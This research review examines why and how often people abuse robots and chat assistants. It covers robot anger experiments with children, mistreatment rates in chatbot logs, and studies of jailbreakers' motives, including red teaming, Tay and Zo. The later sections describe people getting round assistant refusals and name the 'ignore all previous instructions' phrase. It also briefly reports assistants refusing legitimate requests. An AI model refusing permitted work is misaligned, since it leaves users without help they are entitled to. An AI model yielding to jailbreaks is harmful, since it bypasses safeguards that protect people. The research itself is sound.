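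According to Choi, most two- to four-year-olds didn't clearly understand that hitting Shelly was wrong, and they often kept hitting it until their parents told them to stop.

The church robot that Blair and colleagues observed also suspended an interaction, and a visitor insulted it for doing so. The children playing with Shelly wanted it to come back, but the church visitors were amusing themselves with off-topic remarks and may not have minded losing a conversation about a church.

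This was one remark during a three-day pilot, so it's weak evidence that ending a conversation provokes abuse. The group was already testing the robot, and one of them might have insulted it anyway. The robot could talk to only one party at a time, so ending the conversation also freed it for other visitors who may have wanted a turn. Operators of chat assistants face a similar choice about when to end a conversation.

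Blair and colleagues recommend putting up a "fun" sign to explain what a public robot is for. A sign could also explain that the robot will stop talking if people keep changing the subject, so that visitors know the rule in advance, as the children playing with Shelly did.

### Acting angry

Some early tour-guide robots showed an angry face when people persistently blocked them. Nishiwaki and colleagues tested whether anger works and which kind works best.

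They began by showing ten members of their laboratory videos of real robot abuse and asking how they would behave if they were the robot and felt angry. The answers suggested three kinds of anger:

- *Furious* anger is loud and energetic. The robot turned left and right, swung its arm as if shaking the person off, and spoke faster and at a higher pitch: "Get out of the way, now!"
- *Quiet* anger is restrained. The robot looked down, moved its arm as if swinging a clenched fist, and spoke in a lower but louder voice.
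- *Scolding* anger resembles an annoyed teacher. The robot pointed at the person and lectured them, using words that were slightly too difficult for a child in order to seem intelligent.

In an online survey, 112 adults watched videos of the robot and recognised all three as anger.

### How the robot's anger builds up

The robot didn't become angry immediately. It kept an anger score, *A*, from 0 to 100, which rose while somebody blocked it and fell more slowly when its path was clear. After *t* seconds, the new score was:

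- min(100, *A* + 2*t*) if somebody was blocking the robot
- max(0, *A* − 0.5*t*) if nobody was.

The robot stayed calm while its score was below 65, showed mild anger from 65 and strong anger from 95. If the score started at zero, continuous blocking would make the robot mildly angry after 32.5 seconds (65 ÷ 2) and strongly angry after 47.5 seconds (95 ÷ 2). From 100, the score would take 70 seconds without interruption to fall back to 65, and 200 seconds to return to zero.

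With these numbers, people can bother the robot quite a lot without making it angry. If a child blocks it for 30 seconds, its score rises to 60, but two minutes of being left alone brings the score back to zero. In general, the score builds up over time only if people block the robot more than a fifth of the time.

The formula also measures how long the robot has been blocked, but not who blocked it. If three children take turns blocking it for 20 seconds each, the robot shows mild anger during the second child's turn and strong anger 7.5 seconds into the third's, even though the third child has blocked it for less time than the others. This didn't matter in an experiment with one child at a time, but in a mall the robot could shout at the wrong person.

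### What happened when children met the angry robot

The researchers recruited 24 children aged seven to nine, but discarded one child's data because the robot broke down. Each child solved arithmetic problems for six minutes, then spent a six-minute break in a room where a Robovie drove back and forth. They did this four times, once with a calm robot and once with each of the three angry ones, in an order that varied between children. All four were the same robot with a different hat and name tag.

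When a child kept blocking the calm robot, it repeatedly asked the child to move. Most of the children called the robot kind, and two compared it to a police officer.

An adult student first blocked the robot by standing in front of it, then invited the child to try. After the child had seen the robot show both mild and strong anger, the student sat down in a corner and told the child to carry on if they wished. If the child wasn't interacting with the robot after three minutes, or after five, the student encouraged them to return to it. The researchers counted only what happened while the student sat in the corner.

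On average, the children blocked the calm robot 4.65 times and the furious one 2.91 times, a 37% reduction (p = .011). The quiet and scolding robots didn't differ significantly from the calm one. Anger also didn't significantly change the total time children spent blocking the robot.

That last result matters to an operator, because a robot loses as much time to one long obstruction as to several short ones. The researchers think a few very persistent children, who blocked the robot for long periods whatever it did, may have obscured a difference. Four other children spent less than ten seconds in front of the robots across all four sessions, so anger could hardly reduce that time.

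The experiment shows more about discouraging children from coming back than about stopping them the first time. By the time the student sat down, the child had already seen the robot become strongly angry. The robot's score was probably still high, so it would need about a minute undisturbed to calm down. In a mall, a child who blocked a calm robot for 20 seconds and left would never see it get angry.

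Children also found things to do that the robot couldn't respond to. It reacted only to people in front of it, so they often walked behind or beside it. One child lay down in its path and pretended to sleep.

The children may have been imitating an adult, or doing what the adult wanted. Nishiwaki and colleagues reply that children outside the laboratory also start abusing robots after seeing others do it, and that most of the children in the study paid almost no attention to the student once they were left to themselves. Still, the student's encouragement may have brought back children who would otherwise have walked away. The blocking in the laboratory was also much milder than the kicking and punching in the mall.

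The researchers could also test whether seeming intelligent protects a robot, as Bartneck and Hu's hammer experiment had suggested. Children rated the scolding robot as more intelligent than the furious or quiet ones, but it was the furious robot that they blocked less often than the calm one. Perceived intelligence may matter more when an adult has orders to destroy a robot than when a child is deciding whether to stand in front of it.

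### Should a robot frighten children?

The strategy that worked in the laboratory was also the one children most often described as scary. One objection is that robots should never deliberately frighten people, even if that is the best way to prevent abuse. Adults could instead teach children to leave robots alone, as they teach them not to mistreat animals. Some people would go further and make violence against robots illegal.

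Nishiwaki and colleagues take the objection seriously, but argue that allowing abuse may also harm children. They suggest that children who bully a robot at school might become more likely to bully one another. They think limited anger from the robot could be acceptable there if parents and teachers agreed to it, but that the robot should try other methods first and get angry only with children who keep ignoring polite requests. They add that few people would be shocked if a dog got angry at someone who kept poking it.

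The comparison with a dog has limits, because a company would choose how frightening to make its robot and would be partly responsible for the results. The researchers ask who should be held responsible if a robot frightens a child too much, but they leave the question open and call for more debate about whether robots should express anger at all.

The argument about bullying can also support the other side, because a robot that gets its way by shouting may teach children that shouting works. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, and a one-afternoon experiment couldn't measure either.

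Gentler forms of rejection may hurt people too. *Preliminary Prototyping of Avoidance Behaviors Triggered by a User's Physical Approach to a Robot* (2025) proposes a robot whose "dislike" builds up when someone physically approaches it, then fades over time. Depending on its relationship with the person, the robot might avoid them or push them away without causing pain. The designers haven't evaluated it yet, but they warn that rejection by a familiar robot could be particularly shocking and recommend telling users about the robot's behaviour in advance.

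### Do responses fail because they are entertaining?

A common explanation for the failures is that the robot's reaction entertains the person abusing it. People laughed at the campus robot's orders, and children treated Shelly's brief disappearance as a reward. In the anger experiment, 13 of the 23 children expressed curiosity or amusement about the robot's behaviour. One said, "It was scary, but I wanted to hear what the robot would say."

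But entertainment can't have been all that mattered. The furious robot was loud and energetic, one child was "thrilled the most" by it, and two others called it the most memorable. Yet the children blocked it less often than the calm robot, which just kept asking them to move.

Fear fits the results better. Nishiwaki and colleagues counted how many children used particular words to describe each robot in the interviews:

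| Robot | Called it angry | Called it scary | Obstructions compared with the calm robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4 | 0 | Average of 4.65 |
| Furious | 10 | 9 | Average of 2.91 (p = .011) |
| Scolding | 9 | 7 | No significant difference (p = .158) |
| Quiet | 11 | 5 | No significant difference (p = 1) |

The quiet robot had no detectable effect, although more children called it angry than any other robot. So it doesn't seem to be enough for children to recognise that a robot is angry. More children called the furious robot scary than any other, but the gap was small, at nine children to seven, and the researchers didn't ask the children to rate how scary each robot was.

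A more plausible explanation is that people weigh what they enjoy about a reaction against its drawbacks. A child can ignore a robot's request without consequence, so even a slightly amusing one may be worth provoking. Shelly's disappearance was fun too, but it meant 14 seconds without playing, which was enough to discourage abuse. The furious robot was both exciting and frightening, and for some children the fear seems to have mattered more.

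This explanation could fit any result, because we can always say that a response failed because it was too entertaining or worked because it was too unpleasant. To test it, researchers could ask one group of children to rate how funny and how scary each reaction is, then see whether the ratings predict how often other children provoke the robot in a mall. They should also include a robot that doesn't react at all, to find out whether polite requests encourage abuse or merely fail to stop it.

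The explanation also applies only to people who want a reaction. A protester who blocks delivery robots to defend couriers' jobs won't stop just because the robots have become boring. The visitor who insulted the church robot may have been annoyed that it had stopped responding.

Even with children, a frightening response may lose its effect. Each child in the experiment spent only six minutes with the furious robot, and one of them had already noticed that "Robots do not hit, but a person might." A child who passes the same robot every week could learn that its angry display has no consequences. Shelly's penalty might keep working for longer, because a child loses 14 seconds of play with each hit, but only while the child still wants to play with the robot.

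## How, and how often, do people mistreat chat assistants?

In the most detailed study of chat logs, users mistreated the assistant in about 0.9% of their messages, mostly through jailbreaks or pressure for sexual content rather than insults. A much larger share of people have sworn at a chatbot at least once. Many were reacting to a mistake by the assistant, but some users are hostile from their first message.

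### Early chatbots

In *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, De Angeli and Brahnam (2008) analysed spontaneous conversations with Jabberwacky, an online chatbot made for entertainment. They found that 10% of the word stems were abusive and that about 11% of the sample concerned hard-core sex.

If a tenth of word stems are abusive, the share of abusive remarks could still be different. If every message had ten words and one was a swear word, all the messages might be abusive, but only a tenth of the words would be. A few people typing nothing but obscenities could produce the same figure.

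Users also tested what Jabberwacky could understand and kept raising the question of who was human and who was a machine. De Angeli told Times Higher Education that fun couldn't entirely explain the abuse, because some people seemed to see machines as a threat that needed putting in its place. Others treated the chatbot like a new friend.

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021), in *ConvAbuse*, compared three systems:

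- *ELIZA* imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. The conversations date from 2002 to 2007.
- *Alana v2* chatted with Amazon Alexa users in the United States in 2017 and 2018.
- *CarbonBot* tried to persuade people on Facebook Messenger to buy carbon offsets for their flights, in 2019 and 2020.

Eight gender studies students labelled 6,837 messages, with at least three of them judging each one. About 20% of their labels were "abusive", but this isn't a rate of abuse, because the researchers had picked extra ELIZA and Alana conversations that contained profanity or terms from a list of hate speech. The students labelled all of CarbonBot's messages, and 6.7% of those labels were "abusive".

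Even 6.7% may be a poor estimate for today's assistants. CarbonBot was trying to sell something, which could have annoyed people, and ELIZA could do little except turn users' words into questions. People who can't get anything useful from a chatbot have more reason to play with it or insult it than people who need help with a spreadsheet.

### Counting mistreatment in 1.5 million messages

Zeng and colleagues count three kinds of behaviour as mistreatment: hostility toward the assistant, pressure to override its rules, and pressure to produce harmful content. Their dataset contains 1,498,473 user messages sent to 25 models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

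Together, the word list and the moderation system flagged 4.96% of the messages. That total includes sexual and violent material that wasn't aimed at the assistant. The share falls to 3.00% if we count only the word list's matches and the moderation system's harassment and hate labels.

The researchers then had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge samples of the flagged messages. A message flagged by the word list counted only if the user was speaking in their own voice and addressing the assistant, so requests to translate an insult or write a rude character's dialogue didn't count. For messages with harassment labels, the model checked whether the flagged content was aimed at the assistant. One researcher redid 107 of the judgements without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with at least 83% of them in each of the four groups.

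The corrected rate comes from multiplying each group of flagged messages by the share that the judge accepted:

| Flagged by | Messages | Share accepted | Estimated mistreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | About 11,260 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | About 1,130 |
| Harassment labels only | 13,244 | 8.1% | About 1,070 |

The total is about 13,470 messages, or 0.90%.

After the same kind of correction, jailbreaks make up 0.35% of all messages and pressure for sexual content 0.32%. Profanity, insults and threats, which are what people usually mean by abuse, together make up only about 0.13%, or roughly one message in 800.

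The true rate of mistreatment could be much higher. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither method had flagged and found mistreatment in four. If that share held throughout the collection, more than a tenth of all messages would qualify. But 29 messages from one part of the data are too few to support that estimate, and all four cases involved pressure for content or role-play, so they aren't evidence that the study missed many insults.

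The bigger problem is that these conversations took place in 2023 on a site for testing models, many of which were crude by current standards. An office worker using an assistant in 2026 has different reasons to swear at it and probably fewer reasons to try a jailbreak. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent assistants in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, but they used scripted abuse, so their results don't measure how often real users are abusive.

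### How many people have done it?

Newer figures come mostly from companies and count users rather than messages. Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, reports a figure from the analytics company Searchable that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot. According to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, Searchable also found 19.1 offensive expressions per 10,000 words in 8 million messages that people had voluntarily shared from conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026.

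A third of users can be abusive at some point even if very few messages are abusive. Someone who sends 1,000 messages in a year and swears at the assistant in two of them counts toward that third, but 99.8% of their messages are harmless.

Survey estimates of how many people mistreat chatbots vary widely. heise online's *Men insult AI bots* reports that 6% of 1,005 people told Bitkom, a German industry association, that they had insulted a chatbot. Williams's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* cites a Tidio survey in which most people had sworn at a chatbot.

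Differences in the questions may explain much of the gap. Someone who types "why the hell won't this work" has sworn at a chatbot but may not think they have insulted it. People may also forget an outburst or be embarrassed to admit it, which would make rates of abuse lower in surveys than in logs. Tidio's survey also covered customer support chatbots, which people often turn to after something has gone wrong.

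Men seem to be ruder to chatbots than women are. In the Bitkom survey, 9% of men and 3% of women said they had insulted a chatbot. Searchable found that men used 33% more derogatory language, according to NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*. Talker Research's *48 of americans think you should speak politely to ai* reports a survey of 2,000 Americans in which 34% of men and 20% of women approved of rudeness to AI. None of these measures shows that men commit more of the sustained abuse.

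The effect of age is less clear. In *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, 葉 (2026) reports that Searchable found more swearing among people aged 35 to 44 than among those aged 18 to 24. In shopping malls, by contrast, children do most of the recorded robot abuse. But a comparison of adults can't show whether children abuse chatbots, and the 35-to-44 group may swear more because they use assistants for frustrating work.

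Most people say they are polite to chat assistants. Moore (2026), in *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI*, reports that some even apologise to AI. An earlier survey in TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* also found that about 70% were polite, and roughly two thirds of the impolite users said they were just being brief, which isn't abuse.

### Frustration or sport?

Searchable's analysis gives the most direct estimate of how much hostility follows a failure. 葉 reports that 52% of hostile messages came after the assistant ignored instructions, gave a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% came after it refused a request or lectured the user.

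That leaves 40%, but some of those messages may have been provoked. Someone might be annoyed by slow replies or by an unrelated problem at work. The figures also depend on Searchable correctly identifying why each person was angry.

Experiments support the link between chatbot failure and abuse. Brendel and colleagues built errors into their chatbot, and these led to frustration and then aggression. TU Dresden (2024) reports that around 10% of users in its chatbot experiments were aggressive, so most people put up with a bad chatbot without abusing it. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people often responded to invented answers by lowering their expectations or changing how they would rely on the system.

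Refusals could cause more trouble than Searchable's 8% suggests, at least among people who often run into them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) collected 170 comments about users' frustrations with chat assistants. The two main complaints were invented answers and censorship, which included refusals of legitimate requests. Making an assistant refuse less might please users who complain of censorship while giving others more wrong or harmful answers.

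Chatbot Arena has much more hostility that the assistant could not have provoked, because it came in the user's first message. Its conversations averaged fewer than two user messages, so over half of those messages were opening ones. The word list flagged 2.43% of the opening messages, or about 18,900, which is 59% of all 31,755 flagged messages.

Jailbreaks explain part of this, since people often paste them in at the start. But by the same calculation, roughly half of the flagged swearing, insults and threats also appear in opening messages. Many of those flags are false alarms, and some users may have arrived angry after another conversation, but the assistant hadn't yet done anything wrong in the current one.

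Differences between models also suggest that some people arrive intending to be hostile. The share of conversations with messages labelled as harassment ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small model. Most of that difference appeared in users' first messages, where rates ranged from 0.20% to 7.03%. After a reply, rates ranged from 0.34% to 2.26%.

Zeng and colleagues think that models with few restrictions attracted people who wanted explicit or toxic material. Users may also have adapted their opening messages to the model they chose. So a model that receives a lot of abuse doesn't necessarily cause it.

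The distinction matters because a correct answer may calm a frustrated user but would do nothing for the Jabberwacky user described in De Angeli's *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents* (2009). That person opened with an obscenity, ignored a request not to be rude, and kept up a long pornographic conversation even after the chatbot changed the subject to cake.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, draws a similar line. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) added a rule, effective 12 November, about abusive behaviour towards its models. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the rule covers only extreme, repeated cruelty with "no discernible purpose" and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and testing.

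### What happened after an apology or a refusal

Zeng and colleagues also looked at what the assistant had written just before each later message. The word list flagged 3.16% of messages that followed an apology and 1.66% of those that didn't, a difference of 15 per 1,000 messages.

Longer conversations and refusals could produce some of this difference, so the researchers adjusted for them and for other features of the conversation. The odds of a flagged message were still 56% higher after an apology, and they were 97% higher after a refusal. The moderation system's harassment labels showed the same pattern, so errors in the word list are unlikely to have created it.

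One explanation is that assistants often apologised instead of helping. In a sample of genuine apologies, 57% came with a refusal or no real answer. A user who has asked for the same correction three times may be angrier after the third "I'm sorry" than after the first.

But hostility also tends to continue once it has begun. The odds that the word list would flag a message were about 27 times higher if it had flagged the user's previous one. After the researchers accounted for this, the increase associated with an apology fell from 56% to 25%, so some apologies were probably responses to existing hostility rather than its cause.

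Within a conversation, an apology was often followed by more abuse, but models that apologised more received less hostility after their replies on average. These may have been better-trained models, which made fewer mistakes or attracted calmer users. An operator that looked only at the averages might conclude that its assistant should apologise more.

Apologies precede only a small part of the later hostility. About 59,300 of the 721,020 replies in this analysis contained an apology, and roughly 15% of the flagged messages that came after a reply followed one of these. Apologies are a poor way to count failures, because an assistant that gives a wrong answer often doesn't notice and so doesn't apologise.

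Hostility doesn't seem to help the user much. 24 Kanal reports that by the end of the conversation, assistants had resolved 31% of complaints containing profanity, compared with 41% of calm corrections. People probably swear more when the assistant keeps failing to solve their problem, so this difference doesn't prove that swearing makes the answers worse.

### Do a few users account for most of it?

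The Chatbot Arena data contains no user identifiers, so nobody can tell from it whether the hostility comes from a small group of very abusive people or from many users who each had one bad conversation. The strong tendency for hostility to continue within a conversation is consistent with both.

Of the flagged messages, 37% exactly duplicated an earlier one. This doesn't settle the question, because the same person might have sent them repeatedly, or many people might have copied a jailbreak from the same website.

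Searchable's figure of one third suggests that mild hostility is widespread, but a few people could still write most of the serious abuse, as may have been true of the robot abusers on Twitter. To find out whether this is true of chat, researchers would need to follow accounts for several months and report the share of hostile messages from, say, the most hostile 1% of users.

Companies that run assistants could calculate this from their account records. Anthropic lets Claude end persistently abusive conversations and could use how often this happens as another measure of extreme cases, but Goa found no published figures on it.

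### Sexualised and gendered abuse

Sexual harassment was the most common type of abuse in *ConvAbuse*, at about 40%, followed by sexism at 19% and attacks on the system's intelligence at 12%. Cercas Curry and colleagues counted a message such as "I wanna see you naked" as sexual harassment and gendered slurs as sexism, though a message could be both. About 92% of the abuse was aimed at the system, but most of the racism was about somebody else.

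Alana, which had a female name and voice, received significantly more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than ELIZA or CarbonBot. ELIZA had a female-sounding name but communicated only in text, and CarbonBot had no obvious gender. Both received more general insults and more attacks on their intelligence than Alana did. The researchers suggest that a feminine name alone may not be enough to bring out strong gender stereotypes.

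The comparison can't show that Alana's voice caused the difference. Alana was also designed for small talk, and people presumably often used it at home. Someone chatting idly to a speaker in their bedroom may be more inclined to make sexual remarks than someone considering carbon offsets. The researchers sampled CarbonBot's messages differently, too, and the two systems ran years apart.

Other research makes an effect of gender more plausible. Cercas Curry and colleagues cite an earlier study in which female chatbots received more sexualised abuse than male ones, and De Angeli reports that harassment is frequent when a chatbot has a female body on screen. Very humanlike female robots also attracted far more objectifying YouTube comments than male ones. The best test for an assistant would be to randomly assign names and voices to the same system. If people harassed the female-sounding version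 more, the small talk and the setting couldn't explain the difference.

Sexual messages to general-purpose assistants often differ from those Alana received. In the Chatbot Arena data, the moderation system flagged 2.58% of user messages as sexual, but many of these asked the model to write erotica or play a character, which isn't necessarily harassment. Counting such requests as abuse would exaggerate users' hostility, while ignoring all sexual messages would miss the kind of harassment that Alana received.

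The students who labelled *ConvAbuse* generally considered gendered abuse more serious than insults about intelligence. They rated 53% of attacks on a system's intelligence as mild, compared with 37% of sexual harassment and 17% of sexism. A company that counts every hostile message equally could therefore miss a shift from insults like "you're stupid" to sexual threats.

### What carries over from robots

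Insults, threats, sexual remarks and curious testing all carry over from robots to chat almost unchanged. People also get frustrated with both. The oncology nurses who swore at their hospital's delivery robot were trying to work while it kept getting in their way. An employee whose assistant keeps inventing references is in much the same position, although the employee can usually close the chat window.

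A chat assistant has no body, so people can't obstruct, kick or steal it, and there is no damaged machine to endanger passers-by. Users still make some threats, such as "shut up or I'll delete you", but they normally can't carry them out.

Children who attacked robots usually moved to more serious abuse when others present were also abusing the robot or encouraging them. Chatbot Arena users typically had nobody with them to copy or impress, but in conversations with at least twelve user messages, the share of those messages that a word list flagged for swearing, insults or threats rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. Frustration with the replies could explain the rise, but some of the flagged messages may have been continuing violent or sexual role-play rather than expressing hostility.

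Jailbreaks are the main new form of mistreatment, and people can copy them exactly. The 6,403 messages flagged as jailbreaks contained only 2,199 different texts, and one well-known template accounted for 191 of them. Someone who finds a jailbreak online can paste it into an assistant within seconds, without being angry, whereas someone who sees a video of a delivery robot being toppled still has to find a robot and push it over.

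## Do people who jailbreak or provoke assistants have the same motives?

Some do. Many people who jailbreak or provoke chat assistants do it out of curiosity or for enjoyment, the main reasons the children in the Osaka mall gave for abusing a robot. But about half of the jailbreakers in a British survey wanted information the assistant had refused to give, and other people do it for money, for attention or to expose a risk. Researchers know very little about people who jailbreak assistants to commit crimes, because these people have good reasons to avoid them.

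### Interviews with early jailbreakers

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is the most detailed study of motives. It is based on interviews with 28 people who deliberately made language models produce output that the models' makers didn't want. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and PLOS ONE published the study in January 2025.

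The researchers first approached people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewees included software engineers, university researchers, an artist, a game designer and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates. Most of the interviewees were men, partly because only four of the twelve non-male people the researchers approached agreed to take part.

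The interviews lasted just under an hour on average. The researchers asked people what they did and why, and invited them to demonstrate it. They then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes. This method, grounded theory, builds an explanation from what people say instead of testing a hypothesis. It's good at finding motives but can't show how common each one is. The researchers mostly avoided giving numbers, and by "most" they mean more than 14 of the 28 interviewees.

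### Curiosity and fun

Most of the interviewees jailbroke models simply for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. Another wanted a fight between two fictional characters but got a story in which they discussed their feelings and hugged, and found that more entertaining.

Curiosity was also a common motive. One man described wondering whether a model would do something, then getting "trapped for an hour or two" in trial and error. Curiosity could keep a jailbreaker going much longer than a child provoking a robot in the mall, because a robot's reactions soon become familiar, while a language model can give a different answer each time.

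The jailbreakers and the children also seem to have been curious about different things. The children wanted to see how the robot would react, whereas the jailbreakers most often compared the model to a fortress, with walls and guards to get past. That makes jailbreaking sound more like solving a puzzle than teasing somebody. The jailbreakers' opponent was also often the company. One interviewee defined jailbreaking as getting a model to do something that "its creators did not want".

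Some of the language jailbreakers use suggests a wish for power over the machine. Hobbyists often judged an attempt by whether the model obeyed them. One talked about subjugating AI agents, then asked the researchers not to name him as the source of the remark. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes a researcher who took up the subject after seeing anonymous users discuss how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot. Feeling powerful may be part of the fun for these people, as it may be for a child who makes a robot give way, but neither study measured it.

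### How jailbreakers learn from each other

The interviewees constantly copied one another. One estimated that the community had about a dozen active people on Twitter, who adopted each other's ideas or discussed new ones in group chats. He compared this to improvised comedy. Another had collected examples in a blog post and was anxious not to take credit for other people's work.

Some professional testers copied amateurs' methods. A member of one company's testing team said they had started with an academic framework, but when they had to test a system that produced text, they went back to doing what Twitter users had been doing for months.

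Beginners could join in easily because they didn't need to program. One interviewee challenged friends and family to get a model to say outrageous things, such as how to raise the dead. Inie and colleagues also cite a study of 92 people in which users without specialist training jailbroke models, although those who thought they knew more about jailbreaking tended to do better.

Both groups imitated others, but the children in the mall were probably learning from each other what they could get away with, while the jailbreakers were mostly learning a skill they could practise alone.

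They did have an audience, though, and many mentioned the credit they got for contributing something interesting or for attracting attention on social media. About 100,000 people saw one interviewee's tweet, in which ChatGPT rewrote the song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*. Only one interviewee recalled negative feedback, and it had happened once. The approval may have encouraged them to continue, much as other children's encouragement seems to make robot abuse worse.

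### Wanting an answer

A larger survey suggests that many ordinary users jailbreak assistants for a practical reason. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 British adults who used a chat assistant at least weekly (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025).

They asked people whether an assistant had ever refused a task, and then whether they had tried to get the answer anyway. They didn't ask about "jailbreaking" because many people wouldn't have used the word. Of the 351 people who remembered a refusal, 231 had tried to get around it, which is about two thirds of that group and a quarter of the whole sample.

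The 231 could give more than one reason, and the three main ones were about equally common:

- 129 wanted to explore what the assistant could do and where its limits were.
- 121 did it for entertainment.
- 120 wanted specific information.

The first two motives resemble the children's curiosity and enjoyment. The third has little to do with provoking a reaction, because someone who wants information would prefer that the assistant just supply it. The closest parallel in the robot studies may be the people who stole cookies from the campus robot in *Too good to be true*, although many of them also seemed to enjoy its protests.

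About 32% of the men in the survey had tried to get around a refusal, compared with 16% of the women. But gender didn't predict jailbreaking in a statistical model that also included factors such as age and familiarity with chatbots. The reasons people gave didn't differ significantly by gender or age.

The survey defined jailbreaking very broadly. The definition would include both someone who reworded an innocent question after a mistaken refusal and someone who spent an afternoon trying to get instructions for a crime. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may often be a better description. Their results are good evidence that ordinary users often push back against refusals, but they don't reliably show how many users are seriously adversarial.

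### Money, work and principle

Some people jailbreak assistants because it's their job. Companies call this work red teaming, and its purpose is to find a system's weaknesses so that the developers can fix them. *Organization Matters* (2025) is based on interviews with 17 people in or close to this work in China, including employees of technology companies, university researchers and staff of independent testing firms.

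Companies also recruit outsiders to attack their systems. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic invited 405 people to test a system designed to block jailbreaks. Applicants described themselves as newcomers, part-timers or hobbyists, or full-time bug-bounty hunters, who report flaws to companies for payment. Most of those invited had tried jailbreaking before.

A person can start out breaking assistants for fun and later get paid to do it. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed wanted to be hired to do it, and another wanted to keep up with developments so he could continue working in his field. Hobbyists and professionals might send the same message, so it would be hard to tell them apart from a chat log.

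Members of the public can earn money by finding jailbreaks, but nobody pays passers-by to kick delivery robots. Robot makers do sometimes shove their own machines.

Other people object to the assistant's rules, or to how it applies them. One person in the British survey said that the assistant had misunderstood the request and that "I was doing nothing wrong". Another was writing a book and had trouble with a gory scene. Like Carolyn Marvin, who blocks delivery robots on principle, these users have a complaint that a friendlier machine wouldn't settle. But Marvin wants the robots to stop working, while the novelist wants more help from the assistant.

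Several of the early jailbreakers hoped to warn people. One wanted to show that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, didn't have powerful AI under control. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) proposes another public-spirited use, in which people try to expose social media accounts they suspect are bots spreading conflict. The best-known example is a screenshot of an apparently pro-Russian account revealing that it is a bot, but nobody has verified the screenshot.

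### Tay and the crowd

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours users had it posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. It had posted more than 93,000 tweets, according to *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016).

Some of Tay's worst posts were users' own words, because the chatbot would repeat text on request. But Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, says that Tay was also designed to learn from conversations, and that it used racist remarks in its replies to other people.

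People on the message boards 4chan and 8chan were showing each other what they had got Tay to say. Know Your Meme reports that one 4chan thread attracted 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots. Its readers could see that provoking Tay worked and that others enjoyed the results, and both would have encouraged people to try it themselves.

It's less clear whether anyone organised the crowd. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". Walker doubted this, arguing that people don't need a plan to say outrageous things to a chatbot and that outsiders often mistake a subculture's spontaneous behaviour for a conspiracy. Microsoft also had an interest in blaming attackers instead of its own design. The size of the thread doesn't show whether people coordinated, because one person can post many replies without ever talking to Tay.

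The motives of the people who provoked Tay are mostly conjecture, since nobody seems to have interviewed them. They seem most likely to have done it for fun, because they shared the results for each other's amusement. But some may have believed the racist slogans or wanted to embarrass Microsoft, and a person could easily have had all three motives. Neff and Nagy analysed 1,000 tweets about Tay and found that people tended to see it either as a victim of bad users or as a threat to humanity, but this doesn't explain why others provoked it.

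Microsoft's next chatbot, Zo, provides better evidence that people organise such attacks. Brinkman and Grudin's *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) describes a six-day campaign in which more than 900 people from 4chan and 8chan sent Zo almost 200,000 messages, or roughly 200 each. Members of the Zo team had joined the forums and could watch the attackers discuss their plans. Attackers who found a weakness told the others, who then tried it too.

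Brinkman and Grudin also had judges read the complete logs of 2,000 Zo users and decide what had motivated each one. Among people who showed more than a passing interest, the judges classified 17% as testing Zo and 16% as trolling, or trying to get it to say something inappropriate, usually to embarrass Microsoft. Only about 4% mainly wanted to abuse it. The team had selected users to cover different platforms and levels of use, so these percentages don't represent all Zo users.

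The first three judges agreed about only 20% of users, and 30% of users needed six or seven judges. Most people began by testing Zo, and trolls sometimes pretended to be friendly while they looked for weaknesses. If trained analysts with a person's whole history often disagree about the motive, an assistant is unlikely to identify it reliably from one message.

The setting mattered as well as the people. Microsoft had built Tay on the same technology as XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot with 20 million registered users. XiaoIce seems to have behaved much better. Neff and Nagy note that Chinese social networks are less public than Twitter, which already had a reputation for harassment. A provocation is less rewarding if few people will see it. But XiaoIce also had different users in a different country, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the audience mattered.

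### People with harmful aims

None of the 28 people in the interview study said they wanted to hurt anyone or break the law, but Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to admit to a crime. They were also studying people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and they define red teaming as non-malicious, so a fraudster who kept a jailbreak secret would not have fitted the definition.

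The interviewees seem to have had little to hide. The researchers thank 26 of the 28 by name or pseudonym, and one interviewee later joined the team to help analyse the interviews. He brought useful knowledge of the subject, but his involvement may have made the team more sympathetic to the people it was studying.

Each of the main sources on motives is likely to miss some people:

| Source | How researchers learned the motive | Who is probably missing |
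|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues | Interviewed 28 people, mostly prominent in public discussions | People who keep their jailbreaks private |
| Grosse and Ebert | Asked 231 survey participants for their reasons | People unwilling to admit a harmful purpose |
| Brinkman and Grudin | Had judges read 2,000 users' logs | People who disguised their purpose successfully |

The mall interviews have a similar problem, but probably a smaller one. Researchers approached children they had already seen attack the robot, so they didn't depend on the children to report it.

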